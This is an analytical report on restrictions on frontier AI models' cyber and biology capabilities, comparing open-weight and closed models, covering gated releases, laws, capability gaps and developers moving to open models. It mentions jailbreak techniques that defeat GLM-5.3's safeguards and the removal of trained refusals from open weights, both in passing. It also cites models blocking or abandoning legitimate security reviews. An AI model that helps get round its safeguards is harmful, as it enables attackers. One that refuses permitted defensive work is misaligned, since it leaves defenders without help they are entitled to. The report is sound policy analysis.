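On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first outside release of its new model to a preview for about 20 customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which doesn't make clear who made the final choice. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer.

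Sol did not reach the Critical level under OpenAI's standards. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI still cited uncertainty about how people might combine the model with other tools as a reason for a phased release. The company may therefore have wanted to be cautious anyway, though not necessarily through a list that the government controlled.

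OpenAI objected to making this the normal process but accepted it as the best route to a wide release within weeks. The public release began on 9 July, 13 days later, after CAISI evaluated the model and the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for the company to resolve.

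Thirteen days is a short delay for most developers, but it matters more when the process repeats with every model and officials can decide which companies get access first. A start-up that isn't on the list could spend those days competing with a rival that already has the better model, and it would have no published criteria to meet for early access. OpenAI was also discussing a possible government equity stake at the time. If the government held shares in one lab while reviewing its rivals' releases, published criteria would be even more important.

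Another reason for clear rules is that outsiders can't easily tell whether a department acting by private letter would have treated another company the same way. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. None of the evidence shows that this quarrel caused the June directive, and the government may have treated OpenAI more gently simply because Sol was not yet public.

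Kessler told Congress that labs now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. A lab can still legally decline to take part, but after June it would have to consider the risk of losing a product overnight.

### What the law requires of labs

The executive order does not require misuse safeguards. Binding requirements come mainly from the European Union and American states, and they focus more on managing risk than on which requests a model must refuse.

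The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them against attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Open-source makers are exempt from some of the Act's documentation rules unless their model carries systemic risk.

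California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply according to the scale of training and the size of the company, so they cover large open-weight developers but may not cover small ones. Open-weight developers that are covered have to do most of the compliance work before they publish the weights.

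The state laws may not last in their present form. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, the June order builds on a December 2025 executive order that aims to override state AI laws with federal policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so labs still have to comply unless Congress or a court intervenes.

### What a developer could do during the outage

Fable 5 was unavailable from the evening of 12 June until 1 July, or about 5% of a year. By comparison, an online service that promises 99.9% availability can be down for less than nine hours a year. Developers had no notice, and switching to another cloud provider didn't help, because Anthropic had withdrawn the model everywhere.

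National Law Review advised companies to find every tool that called the suspended models and then reroute or disable it. In practice, a developer with a product on Fable could have proceeded like this:

1. Search the code for Fable's name, and also for aliases (names that stand for whichever model is newest) and for fallback settings that might point to it. Test systems and products from outside suppliers need the same check.
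2. Send the requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed online, and run the product's usual tests on it. This takes the least new code because the account and the API stay the same.
3. If Opus does badly on some tasks, try another lab's model for those, or switch off the feature and tell customers why.
4. When Fable returns, repeat the tests before switching back, because the new classifier may block requests that the old one allowed.

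Developers who had kept their previous model's settings and test results could do most of this in hours. Those whose products depended on a task that only Fable could do had no equally good replacement, since OpenAI's new model was also closed to the public until July. A backup model from a second lab protects against an order aimed at one company, but may not help if officials restrict every model above a certain level of ability.

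An open-weight model running on a developer's own hardware would have kept working. It would have been most useful to developers who had tested it before 12 June and knew which parts of their product it could handle.

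## How far open-weight models undercut restrictions as a safety measure

Attackers can download the same open-weight models that would have kept developers working through the June outage. A filter on Claude or GPT protects people only while attackers can't get the same help from an open-weight model, so the safety case for restrictions depends on how capable those models are.

### Marginal risk

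Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. For a new open-weight model that is good at hacking, they would look like this:

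1. Describe the threat: who would attack what, and how.
2. Work out how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist, such as software updates and network monitoring.
4. Give evidence of what the release would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

How much risk an open model adds can depend on whether it is compared with closed models or with older technology. It may give someone planning misuse much more help than a search engine but no more than Claude. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, was too limited to show how much risk open models added beyond older technology.

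The same reasoning applies in reverse to a restriction on a closed model. Its benefit depends on Δp, the amount by which it lowers the chance of a catastrophe:

Δp = p₁ − p₀

Here p₁ is the chance of a catastrophe if everyone can use the closed model without filters, and p₀ is the chance if attackers can use only open models and other tools. A better open model raises p₀ towards p₁, so the restriction prevents less even though the world has become more dangerous. If the open model fully matches the closed one, the restriction prevents almost nothing but still burdens legitimate users.

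Judging releases by their marginal risk overlooks how small increases add up. If five labs in turn each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little risk, even though the total increase is large.

Anthropic already applies something like this standard to Fable, whose classifiers are stricter about flaws that other widely available models miss. If Anthropic follows its own rule, ordinary customers should be able to do more security work with its models each time open models improve.

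### The measured gap

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It combined many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it then found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model.

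The size of the gap depends on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamplings of the benchmark data, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 at its release on 20 April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 153.5 the previous November, so under the stricter rule Kimi was at least five months behind at release.

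For restrictions on hacking, ability at hacking matters more than general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI used two kinds of test:

- **Short tasks.** The models got five attempts at each of 70 problems, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that typically need ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.
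- **Long attacks on simulated networks.** The main one was a 32-step break-in that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

American testers got a similar result. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks and GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, overall. The newest figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, dates from October and puts GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model, six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber ability.

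| Measurement (2026) | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May, general ability | The best available each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, July, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, July, cyber ability | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
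| Epoch AI, October, cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show that the gap is steadily closing. AISI's earlier tests had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its measure the gap has narrowed. Epoch's general figure rose from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months this year. The differences are small enough that the choice of tests could explain them. The gap is a matter of months by every measure, and distillation may partly explain its size. A gap of months is short compared with the time many organisations need to replace old software.

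### Why a gap in months can mislead

Epoch gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their makers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Labs also don't always release their best models. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally since February, two months before it announced the model, so measuring from the announcement misses part of the lead.

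A gap in months also doesn't measure how much more capable the best closed model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates this with data from Artificial Analysis. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the firm's index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. If progress comes in jumps, an open model can be a few months behind an ordinary closed model and still lack the ability that worried the labs.

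In AISI's long attack, for example, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. In the spring, Mythos Preview had sometimes completed what appears to be the same attack. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI also warned that its results can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

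Finding a flaw and exploiting it are also different skills, so a test of one may not show a gap in the other. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But GLM-5.3 trailed both on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. The software blogger jyn gives the scores as 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.5% for Sol.

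The gap is smaller in practice for two reasons. AISI did not try to get the best out of the open models, but an attacker with time would. Open models are also cheaper. At the makers' advertised prices, a full run of AISI's long attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. That partly makes up for a lower success rate, although more attempts don't help with a step the model can't do at all.

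These comparisons mostly measure what closed models can do, but attackers are limited to what the filters let through. For an attacker who can't get past Fable's filters, the best available hacking model may already be an open one, such as GLM-5.3.

### What Anthropic found in GLM-5.3

On 29 September, Anthropic warned in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that an open-weight model had reached the level that led the company to withhold Mythos Preview in April. Kumari (2026) reported many of the detailed results in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

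| Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's V8 engine (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Taking control of how a program runs (Anthropic's own benchmark) | 4% of 100 tasks | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6: none |
| Simple techniques for getting past the safeguards | Worked 64% to 100% of the time | Did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on |

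On the first test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The higher ExploitBench scores above include partial credit for unfinished exploits. GLM-5.3 rarely succeeded on Anthropic's own benchmark, but the older models had never succeeded on it.

Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model to look for unknown flaws. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on a computer when its user visited a malicious page. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two known flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. The people in these sessions were security researchers, so the results are better evidence of what skilled attackers gain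 than of what beginners gain.

Anthropic chose the tests and would benefit if customers feared a cheap competitor, but CAISI had already given GLM-5.3 its high cyber rating 12 days earlier. jyn had also raised the alarm before Anthropic did, and thinks Anthropic is right despite its financial motive. Epoch's gap of six to seven months is less alarming. If Epoch counted back from GLM-5.3's launch in August, that gap puts the model level with closed models from early in the year, before Mythos Preview. So GLM-5.3's matching Mythos Preview on ExploitBench doesn't mean it does so on everything, and by September the best closed models were well ahead of Mythos Preview.

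Progress is uneven. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model from the summer, and found it far behind the leading US models on exploits but ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. This matters less than it would for a closed model, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards trained into an open one.

So far there is little sign of damage. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu published the weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Lambert considers this a reason not to ban open models, and it does count against the prediction of an immediate wave of attacks. But a month is a short time, given that OpenAI took a week to notice an attack by its own models, and investigators may never learn which model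 an attacker ran on a private machine.

### The head-start argument

Even if open models catch up within months, a lab can use those months to strengthen defenses. Fasano and colleagues make this case for Project Glasswing, whose partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. AISI also describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

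A simple model shows how much a few months can achieve. Suppose defenders find all the flaws on the first day, and repairs take three months on average. If every unrepaired flaw is equally likely to get fixed in any given month, the share fixed after t months is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/3)

After four months, 74% of the flaws are fixed, and after seven months, 90% are. Of 10,000 flaws, about 2,600 would still be open if a rival model arrived after four months, and about 1,000 if it arrived after seven. The three extra months would therefore cut the number of flaws attackers could use by more than half.

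The example depends on several assumptions, and none of them fully holds:

- **Repairs are quick.** If the average repair takes 12 months, only 28% of the flaws are fixed after four months and 44% after seven.
- **Nobody writes new flaws.** If programmers add 500 a month and these also take three months to fix, about 2,300 flaws are open after seven months instead of 1,000. Defenders can reduce this by checking new code with the same model before they publish it.
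- **Defenders find what attackers will find.** If they catch only 80% of it, the share fixed after seven months falls from 90% to 72%.
- **A flaw counts as fixed only when users have installed the repair.** A repair that sits on the maker's server protects nobody.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had early access to Mythos Preview and provides the best evidence that the head start is real. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Part of the increase came from Mozilla's own methods for directing the models and filtering their output, which *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) says had also improved dramatically. Firefox is also a favourable case because it has a paid security team and can send updates to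 users quickly.

### When a repair helps the attacker

Attackers can study a security patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. This used to require scarce experts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built working exploits for 8 of the flaws without human help. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. These attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. Anthropic's public models could also do some of this with their safeguards off.

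An open model can now also turn security fixes into working exploits. Epoch reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had done this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the code for these fixes but had not yet sent the updates to users, so even someone who installed every update immediately would have been exposed for a time.

Finding more flaws can make organisations that are slow to install repairs less safe, because every repair released during the head start gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes. Once attackers have a capable model, that clue is enough for them to exploit the flaw. jyn considers installation the hard part, because critical systems may need a technician on site or a carefully staged update to avoid downtime. A repaired Linux kernel also doesn't protect a power company that runs a 2012 version of Windows.

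Funding the installation of repairs may therefore help as much as restricting a model for longer. In the simple model above, cutting the average repair time from three months to six weeks gets 93% of flaws fixed if attackers are delayed by four months, which is more than a seven-month delay achieves with the three-month average.

Once open models can do what Mythos Preview did in April, blocking ordinary customers from that level of work gives defenders no further lead, so a restriction justified by a head start should no longer apply there. The same argument still supports limits on what newer models such as GPT-6 Cyber can do beyond that level.

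### Defenders who get less than attackers

The security researcher Saxe complained in June, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, that attackers were getting open models close to the frontier just as regulation was limiting access to frontier models. He wrote that attackers could now run long hacking jobs with no lab watching, while the labs denied defenders Mythos. He expects a black market in unmonitored access to open models, like the existing ones for malware and stolen passwords.

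*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) argues that labs have concentrated on whether models help attackers and mostly ignored what happens when safety measures deny help to defenders. In July, Hugging Face's responders were denied help this way and switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. It ran on the company's own machines, so they didn't have to send the attack logs, or the passwords in them, to another company. The developers of OpenWorker, an open-source project, asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for a security review of their code. One stopped early, and the other proposed passing the job to a weaker model.

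The labs' main answer is vetted access through Daybreak and Glasswing, which has widened since Saxe wrote. Whether a defender without it is worse off than an attacker depends on the task:

| Defender's task | Fable without vetting | An open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging, secure coding, reading logs | Normally answers, apart from mistaken blocks | Answers, but is generally less capable |
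| Finding a common kind of flaw | Answers many requests but blocks a large share | Can be as good or better |
| Proving that a flaw is exploitable | Blocks the request; an older Claude model may answer | GLM-5.3 sometimes succeeds |
| A long, authorised attack test | Blocks the request | Answers, but may stall partway |

Semgrep, a company that makes tools for checking code, made a direct comparison for the second row. It tested models on a type of flaw that lets one user see another's data by changing an identifier in a request. SC Media reported that GLM-5.2 did better than Anthropic's Claude Code, even without extra software to guide it. But the test covered only one type of flaw, and Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison stressed that open models had not caught up with Mythos's most consequential abilities.

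The complaint is strongest for exploit work. A blocked Fable user falls back to Opus 4.8, and nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3. But if Opus also refuses, its ability doesn't matter, and an open model that succeeds only sometimes is more useful.

Still, defenders can download the same open model as attackers, so restrictions on closed models don't leave an unvetted defender with a weaker tool than a criminal has. The defender does lose the advantage that the best closed model would have given, while vetted competitors keep it. That advantage matters because a defender has to find nearly every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Restrictions hurt some defenders more, because a hospital without suitable hardware, or a contractor whose clients forbid Chinese models, can't use GLM-5.3 as easily as a criminal can.

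Labs can reasonably argue that restricting their newest models still helps. If Anthropic removed Fable's cyber filters, attackers would get a better model than GLM-5.3 at the same time as unvetted defenders. The argument is much weaker for work that GLM-5.3 can already do well, because blocking that work mainly affects people who obey the rules.

### Why a delay buys less in biology

The head-start argument depends on defenders being able to fix weaknesses quickly, which they can't do in biology. If a vaccine or treatment took ten years on average to develop and distribute, the formula above would give a 3% chance of having it after four months and 6% after seven. A delay could still help, for example if governments used it to tighten controls on the sale of synthetic DNA, but a few months would do little to make people safe.

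The value of biology restrictions depends almost entirely on attackers having no equally capable open model. Keeping the ability from spreading may be worth a great deal until such a model exists. After that, a filter on Fable prevents very little and provides no head start.

The gap figures don't show which of these situations applies. AISI warns that its cyber results don't carry over to other abilities, and biology could easily be different, since a model can practise hacking on a computer but not growing a virus. There is more direct evidence on safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the US models it used for comparison, but a model that answers more questions doesn't necessarily answer them correctly. To justify Fable's biology filters, Anthropic would need to compare Mythos and the best open models on the same hard biology tasks, and publish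 enough of the results for others to judge.

### Can an open model be safe to publish?

Instead of relying on refusals, the maker of an open model can try to keep it from learning dangerous knowledge by removing texts on the subject from the training data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without material related to biological threats. The filtering didn't hurt the models' performance on unrelated tasks, and they stayed largely ignorant of the subject even after the researchers trained them on up to 300 million tokens of text about it.

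Filtering the training data is more promising than refusal training, because it leaves much less for an attacker to uncover. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool. They were also tiny by 2026 standards. A much larger model might work out some of what the filter had removed, and a state or a rich company could afford far more retraining.

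The method suits biology better than cybersecurity. A general-purpose model doesn't need detailed virology, but it does need to know programming, and much of hacking is programming. The maker of an open model can still decide how much hacking to teach it. According to Axios, Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Leaving out that practice would probably have made the model less dangerous, though also less useful to defenders.

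Zhipu gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first and published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At the three-month average repair time used above, defenders could fix about 15% of the flaws in two weeks. The delay was too short to give them much of a head start, but it shows that an open-weight lab can give defenders early access and still publish. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in August that open models with this level of skill would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

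### Open release as a defence

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, counters that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Once a defender has found a good way to analyse attacks with an open model, anyone can copy the method, including small organisations that no lab has vetted. Cisco has published Antares, a set of open-weight models made specifically to find vulnerabilities in code.

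AISI agrees that open weights have benefits, including for safety research that requires them, some of which AISI does itself. Anthropic also accepts that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems.

Henry Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, calls Delangue's claim overstated and says the industry should not publish dangerous abilities. In his view, attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

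Papadatos's argument is stronger for organisations that install fixes slowly, which probably include most hospitals and local governments. Delangue's is stronger for organisations that can act on the flaws a model finds, such as Mozilla. Publishing a strong hacking model helps attackers and prepared defenders at the same time, so its effect depends on how many organisations are prepared when it is released.

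Government policy has concentrated on closed models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing new models doesn't cover open ones so far. jyn thinks a ban on hosting GLM-5.3-Flash in the United States or Europe would hardly help, since copies would reappear on file-sharing sites and another lab would soon publish something as capable. The model runs on roughly $5,000 to $15,000 worth of hardware, which a small criminal group could afford. A review before publication could still stop the first copy from getting out, but an American rule would bind American labs, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both came from China.

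## What restrictions cost developers and whether they switch to open models

Developers who tire of a closed model's filters, or lose access to it, can switch to an open-weight model. Whether switching is worthwhile depends on which kind of freedom they miss most, how hard their tasks are, and whether they can run the model themselves.

### What an open model gives back

The table covers each of the four parts of developer freedom. It separates running a model on one's own hardware from renting it through a hosting firm, because the firm can impose some of the same limits as a closed lab.

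| What the developer wants | Open-weight model on own hardware | Same model at a hosting firm |
|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | No outside filter, though the licence and the model's trained refusals remain | The host's terms also apply, and it may add filters |
| Knowing which model answers | The weights stay the same until the developer changes them | The host may run a compressed copy that behaves differently |
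| Private data | Prompts stay in house | The host receives the prompts, and the contract says what it may keep |
| Continued access | Nobody can take the copy back | The host can drop the model, though another may offer it |

The ability to use a model for lawful work is the least certain of these gains. Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral published on 29 October, refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests by Mistral's own figures, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral advertises this as the highest rate for any open model. It also says that its safeguards distinguish defensive from offensive work. An honest penetration tester could still run into them, but can train the refusals away, which a Fable customer can't do.

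The licence allows commercial use and further training, but offering the model to others as a service requires a separate commercial licence from Mistral. This probably limits the number of hosts, so a developer who has a dispute with one would have fewer alternatives.

Chinese open models may also avoid political questions or give slanted answers, for example about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. This would be a serious problem for a history tutor but hardly matters for a tool that sorts invoices. Retraining can reduce the problem if the developer knows which subjects to check.

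A complaint about Fable's hidden limits on AI development illustrates the benefit of a fixed model. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026), who owned a small travel app, described training his own reranker, which orders search results, and his own embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. He pointed out that ordinary start-ups now do this kind of work, which used to be done by AI labs. If Claude gave him bad advice about it, he couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had taken effect.

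A travel app is very different from the projects Anthropic said it was targeting, so the limits probably never affected him, but he couldn't check. Anthropic has since made those limits visible. Goldman reports that developers had also complained earlier in the year that unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made it worse. Developers who run an open model from weights on their own disk can at least rule out that someone else changed it.

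The clearest gains from switching to an open model are privacy and continued access, but only for developers who run the model themselves. Someone who uses DeepSeek's own API still sends prompts to DeepSeek. A downloaded model also doesn't improve, and its maker may keep the next version closed.

### Price, hardware and quality

Suppose a coding agent reads 10 million tokens and writes 2 million during a large job. Mistral (2026) charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for Mistral Large 4 on its own service.

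| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million input tokens | $80 | $7.00 |
| 2 million output tokens | $80 | $4.20 |
| Total | $160 | $11.20 |

Fable costs about 14 times as much as Mistral. Agents often reread the same files, and both companies charge much less for input they have recently processed and stored. If 9 million of the input tokens were repeats, the bill would fall to about $90 on Fable and $5.50 on Mistral, ignoring any storage fee. Choosing Mistral would then save fewer dollars, but Fable would cost about 16 times as much.

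Running Mistral Large 4 at home is not realistic for most people. The model has 1.05 trillion parameters (another word for weights). If each takes up 4 bits, or half a byte, the memory needed is

1.05 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 525 GB

The model would take up 2,100 GB at 16 bits per parameter. It uses only about 52 billion parameters for each token, which reduces computation but saves little memory, because the next token may need different parameters. All the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight graphics processors (GPUs). Eight GPUs with 80 GB each would hold the 4-bit version, with 115 GB left for the text it is processing.

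If such a machine rents for $24 an hour, it costs $576 a day whether or not anyone uses it. A firm that would otherwise pay for Fable starts saving money with its fourth large job of the day. Renting the machine is cheaper than using Mistral's own service only if the firm runs more than 51 such jobs a day and the machine can keep up with them. For most small firms, then, the reason to run the model themselves is privacy or control rather than cost. Some open models need far more hardware. Kimi K3 requires at least eight machines with eight GPUs each, according to NeuronFeed, so only well-resourced organisations can run it.

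A cheaper model can still cost more if it fails more often. Say Fable completes 80% of the large jobs and the open model 60%, and each failure costs T dollars of an engineer's time. The two cost the same when

160 + 0.2T = 11.20 + 0.4T

which gives T = $744. If a failure costs more than that, perhaps a day's work, Fable is the cheaper choice. For a job a tenth of the size, the break-even point falls to about $74, or less than an hour or two of an engineer's time. So a fairly small difference in quality can justify Fable's price when a person has to repair the failures, but not when the program can simply try again.

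The success rates in that example are invented, and public scores give only a rough idea of the real ones. Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index as an average of nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Mistral says Large 4 scores higher than any other Western open-weight model, though Chinese ones are ahead of it.

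Scores from different months are hard to compare because the firm revises the tests. It reported a score of 64.9 for Claude Fable 5 in June and 62 for the same model in September.

The gap between open and closed models depends on the work. In Artificial Analysis's rankings by industry, The Decoder reported in the summer, the open model GLM-5.2 came fifth in engineering with a score of 53, two points behind Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. In strategy and operations, the best open model scored only 38. Fable 5 led in every industry. An engineering firm that was content with Sonnet might hardly notice a switch to GLM-5.2, but a firm that needs Fable's full ability would.

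A customer who leaves Fable has not necessarily switched to an open-weight model, because they can also move to another closed one. According to The Decoder, when Fable 5 launched, a full run of the Artificial Analysis tests cost nearly $10,000 with it and just under $5,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, which did about 5.7% worse. In Anthropic's own comparison, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored slightly higher than Fable 5.2 on automating business workflows, at 53.9% against 51.4%.

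### Where developers have gone

The best public figures on switching come from routing services, which let a developer use many labs' models through one account. One of these, OpenRouter, is popular with individual programmers and start-ups. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a similar service for products already in use. Open-weight models' share of tokens has risen quickly on both.

| Service and date | Open-weight share of tokens | Share of spending |
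|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, 2025 | 22% to 25%, with a brief peak of 35% | Not given |
| OpenRouter, mid-April 2026 | More than half, counting only Chinese labs | Not given |
| OpenRouter, early June 2026 | 69.1% of tokens from identified models | Not given |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | Nearly 9% |

The investor Tunguz (2025) noted that open models' share had moved little that year, although they were 10 to 100 times cheaper. The April figure of over half comes from Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), which covers the nine largest vendors, and the June figure of 69% comes from a later post by Tunguz. The two sources count different things, which may explain part of the increase between April and June, but the rise since 2025 is too large to explain that way. Asplund also reports in *OpenRouter growing 29%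 MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models have grown since March from a small fraction of OpenRouter's use to more than half.

Token counts are a poor measure of how much valuable work has moved to open models. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) shows that open models received less than 4% of customer spending in June. In the same month, Anthropic had 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. Customers were therefore paying roughly 14 times as much for an Anthropic token as for an open-model token, presumably because they thought the answers were worth the higher price.

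Dataconomy reports that the programming tool Cline and others offered the Chinese open model MiniMax M2.5 for free, which raised its token count. Developers who try a free model for a week haven't necessarily stopped using Claude.

In July, by contrast, open models' share of spending more than doubled while their share of tokens rose by about a quarter, according to Vercel. The price customers paid per open-model token therefore rose relative to the average across all models. This suggests that customers had begun to give open models more demanding work, or at least to choose more expensive open models.

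Neither OpenRouter nor Vercel represents the whole market, and Constellation Research gives this warning about Vercel's figures. OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing one line of code, so they probably switch more readily than a bank with a yearly contract. The figures exclude companies that buy directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider, which makes open models look more popular than they are. They also exclude companies that run open models on their own machines, which has the opposite effect, and those companies may care most about restrictions.

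Download counts have a different weakness, which is that they don't measure how much a model is used. One company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while another's automated tests download the same file every night.

### Whether restrictions drove the change

No published study appears to separate the effect of restrictions from the effects of price and quality. The timing of the increase suggests that restrictions were not the main cause.

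Open models already had 69% of identified tokens on OpenRouter a week before Fable 5 launched on 9 June, so the protest over its filters and the outage that followed can't explain the earlier increase. Open models' share on Vercel rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, a period that includes both events. But Anthropic withdrew Fable after only three days on sale, so few products can have depended on it, and Claude Opus stayed available. The share also kept rising in July, after Fable had returned. Some firms may have tested an open model during the outage and kept it, but they can't be identified from the totals.

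In July, DeepSeek gained most in personal assistants and other consumer products, where its share of tokens more than tripled in a month. Vercel found that most of the share Google lost there went to DeepSeek. Personal assistants rarely need to write exploits or design proteins, so filters on those subjects are an unlikely reason to leave Google. Price is a much more likely reason. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a cheap model, processed nearly a fifth of all tokens on the gateway.

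Tunguz offers another explanation, unrelated to filters. Use of open models on OpenRouter jumps when labs release new ones and then stays near the higher level. Several Chinese labs released strong models in the first half of 2026, and those releases, together with low prices, could account for most of the growth.

These totals could still hide a real effect on a small group. If restrictions drove every biology company from Claude to an open model, the overall share might barely change. To find such an effect, a researcher could compare customers whose work the filters block with customers whose work they don't:

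effect = (B₂ − B₁) − (O₂ − O₁)

Suppose that after the launch of Fable 5, the open-model share rose from 20% to 45% among biology companies and from 20% to 35% among other companies. Price and quality changed for both groups, so the extra 10 percentage points among biology companies would be a reasonable estimate of the filters' effect, provided that the two shares would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

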